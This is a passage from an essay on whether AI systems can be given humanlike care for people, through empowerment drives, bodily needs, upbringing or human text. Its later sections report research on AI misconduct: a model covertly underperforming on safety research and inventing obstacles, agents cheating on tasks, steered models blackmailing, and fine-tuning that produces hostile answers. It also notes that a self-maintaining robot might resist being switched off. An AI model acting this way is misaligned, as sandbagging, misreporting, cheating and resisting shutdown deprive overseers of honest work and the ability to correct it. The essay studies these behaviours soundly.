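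Like Byrnes, Cannell thinks evolution solved the problem by matching crude innate circuits with better learned ones. If an innate circuit and a learned circuit are repeatedly active at the same time, the brain can use the correlation to find the learned circuit and link it to a drive. He also suggests a shortcut that evolution didn't have. Engineers could train one artificial agent, find the part of its network that represents other agents' values, and build that part into the next agent as its innate guide.

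People's distant goals are hard to predict, so he would have the machine increase their empowerment instead, meaning their ability to influence their own future. One measure of this is the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens afterwards. If every action has a predictable result, the most it can be is:

empowerment = log₂ n

Here n is the number of outcomes the person can bring about. If the robot's owner can reach eight places, her empowerment is 3 bits. If someone locks the front door and leaves her only two rooms, it falls to 1 bit. A robot built to preserve her empowerment would unlock the door without needing to know where she wanted to go.

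Cannell thinks a general learner needs to seek its own empowerment to develop at all, so the machine would start with that drive. By the end of training, it should care about other agents' empowerment instead. He calls balancing the two drives tricky, and expects even the best designs to be selfish early in their development.

Cannell would test the designs in simulated worlds, which he calls simboxes. In one scenario, an agent grows up, competes with others and acquires magical powers. It must then either give up its life to revive and empower all the others, or keep its power to their detriment. Human judges score the choice, but the agent never receives the scores as rewards, so it can't learn to please the judges. The worlds contain no computers, so an agent would find it hard to suspect that it lives in a simulation. Cannell also worries about religion, because an agent that expects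 judgement after death might behave well for selfish reasons.

Researchers would learn more from these tests than from asking a machine about its values. But an agent is easiest to test when it knows nothing about computers or AI, and a useful household robot would know about both. Good behaviour in a world of magic might not carry over to a machine that understands what it is. Cannell's essay presents a design but no results from such worlds. He suggests that a text adventure run by a language model could be a simple first version.

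In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies, Byrnes finds much of this similar to his own plan, but he and Cannell disagree about how complicated human drives are. Byrnes guesses there might be about 30 separate social reactions and suspects Cannell expects more like five. Cannell thinks children learn to seek status because it gives them influence over their parents, while Byrnes thinks the desire for status is innate. If Cannell is right, builders have fewer drives to copy. Still, both accept that describing the whole human reward function could take thousands of lines of simplified code.

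Byrnes's strongest objection is that people want options in order to use them. Suppose the owner spends her savings on a long visit to her sister. This would leave her with fewer options, so a robot designed to maximise them would discourage the trip or try to change her so that she no longer wanted to go. Cannell replies that the robot could aim to maximise her empowerment at a fixed date, regardless of how she uses it later. It could also learn a separate model of her short-term wishes. Byrnes accepts that a fixed date avoids this particular problem.

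He still fears that a machine built to empower humans would replace friendship with something more efficient, such as automatic contracts, and remove people's desire for friends. Cannell would prevent this by giving the machine a conservative idea of what counts as humanity, so that it couldn't change people too much. But that idea, like the model of short-term wishes, requires the machine to have learned a good deal about what people value. Empowerment therefore seems to reduce the need for value learning but not eliminate it.

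### Whether bodily needs would make a machine care

Social drives may not be enough if nothing can be good or bad for the machine itself. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that, like living things, have to keep their own bodies in working order (homeostasis). Soft materials with built-in sensors would let the robot register damage, and events would matter to it because they helped or threatened its survival.

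A simple reward function for this measures how far each internal quantity is from its ideal level:

discomfort = Σ (current level − ideal level)²

The robot receives a reward whenever its discomfort falls. If its battery should be at 80 per cent and is at 50, its discomfort is 900. Charging to 70 per cent reduces the discomfort to 100, so the reward is 800.

This gives the robot a reason to look after itself, but none to look after its owner. It also gives the robot a reason to stop people from switching it off, if its battery would run down or its body would decay while it was off. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued that artificial empathy needs vulnerability as well as knowledge of other people's feelings, and warned that machines with only the knowledge could behave like sociopaths. But vulnerability can produce empathy only if something connects the machine's needs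 with other people's.

Naoto Yoshida and Man tested such a connection in 2024 with simulated agents that had to maintain their own internal states. Some agents could observe a partner's state, while others had their own state directly affected by it. In three simple environments, agents learned to help only when the partner's state affected their own, and observing it was not enough by itself.

Suppose, for example, that a household robot's discomfort from a low battery is 100, its owner's discomfort is 900, and the robot has time to relieve only one of them. If half of her discomfort is added to its own, the robot gains 450 by helping her and 100 by charging its battery. Without this coupling, it gains nothing by helping her, even if it accurately perceives that she needs help. Coupling changes what an agent gains by helping, whereas the overlap training described earlier made language models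 represent themselves and others more similarly.

This is the clearest working demonstration that changing an agent's drives can turn the needs it represents into motives. But the experimenters wrote the connection into the simulation, where each agent's needs were simple numbers. A real robot would have to infer its owner's needs from her face, words and behaviour, which is the problem Byrnes's circuit is meant to solve. The robot might also reduce its shared discomfort by avoiding her, or by giving her something that only made her look content.

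People born unable to feel physical pain show how much understanding someone else's pain depends on having felt it. In 2006, the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared them with people who can feel pain. Both groups gave similar ratings to written descriptions of painful situations and were about as likely to infer pain from faces. But when they watched videos of injuries with no visible faces or cries of pain, the people who had never felt pain gave lower and more variable ratings and reacted less strongly. Among them, those with more emotional empathy judged other people's pain to be greater.

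Feeling pain therefore isn't necessary for recognising it in others or caring about it. However, these people grew up with other human drives and could be frightened, lonely or sad, so they don't show that a machine with no drives would care. High-functioning sociopaths, by contrast, generally feel pain but are little moved by other people's. The two cases suggest that a link between other people's feelings and one's own rewards matters more than having a particular bodily need.

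The results also suggest that a robot that feels no pain might do badly when a person is hurt but doesn't show it. If its owner falls in the kitchen, gets up without a cry or grimace and insists that she is fine, the robot might need a good deal of extra knowledge about falls to realise that she could be hurt.

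## Whether upbringing or human text can replace human drives

Nobody yet knows how to build compassion into a robot, so a company may hope to find an easier way to produce it. The company could treat the robot kindly while it learns, as good parents treat a child, or train it on text by people who already have human drives. Either method changes what the robot learns from but not its innate drives.

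### Raising an AI in a loving family

*Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* argues that no reward formula could capture everything people care about. It proposes giving an AI a closely humanlike mind and raising it much like a child, in a caring environment. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests that AI researchers should learn from parents, grandparents and preschool teachers. De Kai's book *Raising AI* makes a similar appeal, and a LessWrong review, *raising ai by lowering expectations*, agrees that people should think of AI as something to raise instead of an enemy.

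Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thinks that plans to raise a kind AI overlook that kind parenting works on children because of what evolution built into them. *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) compares parenting to a ship's control lever. It retells a science-fiction story in which a captain takes the lever from an alien ship that can fly through asteroids, and his own ship can then do the same. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it.

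Yudkowsky compares the effect of upbringing on kindness to cold weather making some animals grow thicker fur. Such an animal needs all the biological machinery of a permanently furry one, plus a way to sense cold and adjust its fur in response. Someone who sees only the cold and the fur may think the weather alone caused the change. Parents can likewise think upbringing alone makes children kind, because every child they have met inherited much the same machinery. To show how much a pupil depends on that machinery, Yudkowsky imagines sending a lizard to college.

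Children also do more than copy adults. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages develop a new language with a full grammar that no adult taught them. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be easier to build a machine that is always kind than one that becomes kind if its parents are. A loving upbringing would not change the goal of a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible.

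Byrnes agrees, and points out that people who raise wolves or chimpanzees from birth with great affection sometimes get badly injured. He adds that a brain-like AI would keep learning after its upbringing ended. Parents often shape how a child behaves at home, then find that he settles into habits that suit him better once he grows up and moves away. Byrnes would therefore start by assuming that an AI's reward function and the real world will determine its lasting behaviour, and that its upbringing will hardly matter.

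But Byrnes concedes this is too simple. People raised in different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect can do lasting harm. A powerful AI might also do something irreversible before it outgrew its childhood, or edit its own code to make its early desires permanent. He therefore thinks upbringing is worth designing, provided the AI already has suitable social drives. He guesses a loving family would probably work for such an AI, though it may not be necessary or practical.

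The practical problem with upbringing is that live conversation is slow. A brain-like program running a thousand times faster than a brain could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, those hours alone would take about 30 weeks, and a rival that skipped them would finish far sooner. Byrnes suggests instead showing the AI sped-up videos of people, with labels for whom it should admire. He suspects that children learn more from watching people than from being taught, but he calls all this speculation.

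### A chimpanzee brought up beside a child

In 1931, the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella began raising a chimpanzee called Gua alongside their son Donald, and she lived with the family for nine months (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933, *The Ape and the Child*). Gua was seven and a half months old at the start, and Donald was ten months. The couple never caged her or treated her as a pet, and they praised her and explained things to her as they did with Donald.

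Gua learned to eat with a spoon, drink from a glass and open doors. She was more obedient than Donald and kissed people for forgiveness. By the end, she responded to phrases containing 95 different words, compared with 107 for Donald, although both probably reacted to many of the phrases as wholes. She grunted eagerly at the word "orange", even when she couldn't see the speaker or the speaker said it gruffly, but she didn't do this for "grapefruit".

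In other ways Gua stayed a chimpanzee. She lost interest in new objects sooner than Donald did, imitated people less and never learned to speak. The Kelloggs asked whether each behaviour could have developed without a human home. Many of the ways Gua resembled a child or was ahead of Donald could not have. But where she fell short of human behaviour, they found no case in which the shortfall clearly depended on the home.

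Donald was the better mimic, and he often copied Gua. He imitated her grunt for food and learned to crawl from her, although he could already walk. *From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin* (Benjamin and Bruce, 1982) reports that he was using only three words at 19 months, which may be one reason the Kelloggs ended the experiment. They may also have been exhausted, or afraid that Gua was becoming strong enough to hurt him. Donald's mimicry fits Yudkowsky's argument because children seem to come to a family with a strong tendency to copy their companions, even when the companion is an ape.

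Donald and Gua shared a home, but Gua's brain, body and drives all differed from Donald's, so the experiment can't show which of these differences kept her from becoming more human. Her failure to speak may have had little to do with what she wanted. The study also included only one pair, Gua matured faster than Donald, and she had spent her first months elsewhere. The Kelloggs said they would ideally repeat the study for longer, with an ape no more than a month old and with older children in the family.

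Chimpanzees are social animals, so Gua already had social drives. Perhaps she already wanted reassurance after a scolding, and the Kelloggs' home only taught her to ask for it with a kiss. A family raising a robot with no social drives would have even fewer desires to shape.

### Children who grew up without a family

The Kelloggs began their book with stories of children found living in the wild, who never fully adapted to human society. Nobody could tell whether isolation had harmed these children or whether their parents had abandoned them because they were already disabled. A later study in Romania removed most of this doubt by randomly assigning where children were placed.

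*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports a study of 136 children from six institutions in Bucharest, recruited at an average age of 22 months. The researchers excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or abnormal head size, then drew names from a hat to decide who would move to a trained foster family and who would stay in the institution. They compared these children with another 72 who had always lived with their own families.

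Because the two groups were assigned by random draw, they should have had similar genes on average, and so similar innate drives. They differed in the care they received, which makes this the reverse of Gua's case.

When the children were 12, their carers filled in a questionnaire about callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or of concern for others. Children who had lived in institutions scored higher overall than those who never had, according to Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?*. The effect of foster care is less clear. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* (2023) reports no significant difference in average scores between the foster-care group and the group assigned to stay in institutions, but children in the second group were 7.2 times more likely to score above a cut-off for high callousness.

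Both results can be true if foster care mainly helped the few children who would otherwise have become very callous. But a result that appears only at a cut-off is fragile, because moving a few children across the line can change it a lot. The benefit was larger for boys. It seemed to come partly from carers responding to a boy's distress when he was three and a half, while carers' warmth did not explain it. However, children were not randomly assigned to responsive carers within each group, and some boys may have been easier to comfort from the start.

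Another problem is that carers in the two groups may have judged children by different standards. The researchers also did not interfere when children assigned to institutions later left, and many did. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the study had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions. These departures made the groups more alike, so the true effect of living in a family may be larger than the study found. Fostered children were also less irritable at 16, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (2024).

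A second group of Romanian children moved to families in the UK after Romania's government fell in 1989. They were not randomly assigned, but *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains that they had entered institutions very early and that almost none had left before the government fell, so families are unlikely to have picked out the healthiest. Those who had spent more than six months in institutions often had lasting difficulties, including autistic-type symptoms and overfriendliness with strangers. Those who left earlier did about as well as children adopted within the UK.

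*The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (2023) studied 165 Romanian adoptees, 26 of whom had shown marked autistic features in childhood. Recovery varied widely. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (2026) found that children who received psychological treatment or extra help at school tended to improve more.

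These studies support Byrnes's concession, because human drives weren't enough to protect children from extreme neglect. But they don't show that good care can create such drives. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, write that babies usually become attached to particular carers by seven to nine months, and fail to only under extreme neglect. A foster mother doesn't have to teach a baby to want a parent, but a robot without that readiness to form attachments might gain nothing from the same home.

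Neglect can also harm a child's developing brain, so a child's callousness may result from that harm as well as from values learned from a bad example. A robot's upbringing would affect it similarly only if its builders had copied the periods when a child's brain depends on particular experiences.

### Callousness in ordinary families

Psychopathy, a lasting lack of guilt and concern for others, also occurs in people whose parents cared for them well. These people seem to have had a normal upbringing but different drives, and like the high-functioning sociopaths described earlier, they can understand values without holding them. But parents usually provide both the genes and the upbringing, so a callous child in an ordinary family could have got the trait from either.

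Adoption separates the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (Hyde, Waller and colleagues, 2016) studied 561 adopted children and both sets of parents. Children whose biological mothers had behaved more antisocially were more callous as toddlers, even though they had little or no contact with those mothers. Children were less callous when their adoptive mothers praised and encouraged them more, and with enough of this encouragement, the inherited risk had less effect.

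This is good evidence that inheritance and care both matter, and that a child's inheritance affects how much care matters. But it is an imperfect test of drives. The biological mothers also provided the environment in the womb, an affectionate toddler may draw more praise from an adoptive mother, and callousness at that age only roughly predicts adult psychopathy. Genes can also affect attention and learning, not just what a child finds rewarding.

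Later attempts to teach compassion may be too weak to make up for a bad start. In a trial that the 2023 review also covers, teenagers in foster care took a six-week course meant to develop empathy. Their reported callousness did not differ significantly from that of teenagers still waiting for the course.

### What human text can supply

Language models have no human drives and no childhood, but developers train them on text by people who had both. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers would have to craft a sullen teenage AI "line by line", because resentment is an evolved human response. A language model can pick up that response without anyone programming it, because it learns to predict text in which many people return kindness for kindness and insults for insults.

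Training on human text may therefore replace some of the role of human drives. But the text also contains examples of swindlers, bullies and fictional robots that turn on their makers, and learning to predict all of them well doesn't determine which of them a model will act like. Developers then train the model further to behave as an assistant, often by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer.

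The resulting models match people in many respects. They can predict the average rating of everyday behaviour better than almost any individual, though they do worse on dilemmas that divide people. They also have working concepts of emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026) found patterns of activity inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented particular emotions and became active in situations where those emotions would fit.

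When the researchers strengthened the model's pattern for desperation, it became more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. Strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. This shows that a model without human drives can behave somewhat as a desperate person would, though the researchers say it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

Models also exaggerate some human biases. Many people judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of several models and a representative sample of Americans to the same realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They were also more altruistic than people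 when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people lacked. Suppose a neighbour could ask the household robot either "Should I tell her daughter about the fall?" or "Should I keep the fall from her daughter?" A robot with this bias might say no to both, so its advice would depend on which question the neighbour asked. People are also inconsistent, but usually in other ways.

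Models' preferences can be unusual as well. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferred from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. People often value some lives above others too, but they tend to favour those close to them, and few of the people who wrote or rated the model's training text are likely to have wanted this ranking. However, such rankings come from forced choices, and the bias towards "no" shows how much the wording of a question can affect a model's answers.

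### Whether models act on these values

Answers to dilemmas are weak evidence that a model holds the values it expresses. The experiment on emotions is better evidence because it involved changing something inside the model and observing what the model did. It also complicates the distinction between predicting and acting. A language model uses the same network to predict people's behaviour and to produce its own, so a concept it learned for predicting people can influence what it does.

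A model's conduct can still differ greatly from what it says about right and wrong. "Frontier Hazard Tracker" (Gray Swan, December 2026) measured how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

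All these models were trained on a lot of text about why cheating is wrong, so even the ones that cheat most can very likely recognise it. They probably differ much more in whether they avoid it. But a low rate of cheating doesn't prove that a model cares about honesty. It may have learned that people catch cheats, or picked up signs that the scenario is a test.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have acted on a moral concern in a way its developers didn't want. "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the model sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent when presented as making AI more capable. The shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the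 tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring.

This looks more like a held value than any questionnaire answer does, because the model gave up success at its task. But a person with the same doubts could have refused openly, and OpenAI says refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The model instead did worse work without saying so. If it held a value about the purpose of the research, it did not give honesty the same weight. OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause, so the doubts may have accompanied the poor work without causing it.

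Humanlike scruples in the household robot are therefore not necessarily reassuring. If the robot disapproved of its owner's wish to hide her fall, it might agree to keep the secret and then leave the hospital leaflet where her daughter would find it.

### Whether later training matters most

Models trained on similar human text can behave very differently, so the text alone probably does not settle their values. Most of today's leading models are transformer variants trained on overlapping parts of the web, yet their cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests differ almost eightyfold. Two models from the same company had rates of 8.0 and 62.8 per cent. This suggests that training after the first stage affects a model's conduct more than its architecture or original text does. Gray Swan did not test that inference, and the models also differ in size, age and the exact text they learned from. Companies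 publish little about any of this.

Comparisons within one model or family give stronger support. OpenAI found that the gap between safety and other research grew during reinforcement learning, when the model's architecture and original training text were fixed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the further training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training had probably caused both the stronger omission bias and the tendency to say no.

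The clearest case is a controlled experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a user.

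A small amount of later training changed this model's conduct far more than the six-week course changed the teenagers' reported callousness. The two studies measured very different things, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a model's good behaviour as settled character, since values may be easy to instil through text and just as easy to replace.

The original human text still matters, because later training builds on what a model has already learned. The insecure code contained nothing about enslaving anyone, so the model must have connected secretly harming a user with other kinds of villainy, most likely because of what it learned from human writing. On this reading, a model learns a range of characters from human text, and later training makes some of them more likely to appear.

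Researchers could compare the effects of architecture, text and later training by building eight models. They would train two architectures on two collections of text, one of them without stories about treacherous machines, then make two copies of each of the four resulting models and give each copy a different kind of later training. If later training matters most, models that received the same kind should behave alike in tests of cheating and deception, even if their architectures and text differed.

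Such a test would leave out the problem that worries Byrnes most. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before releasing it, but a brain-like AI would keep learning from whatever its reward function favoured. To include this problem, the researchers would have to let all eight models keep learning for a long time, with rewards for something like renewed subscriptions, and see whether any stayed honest when lying earned more reward.
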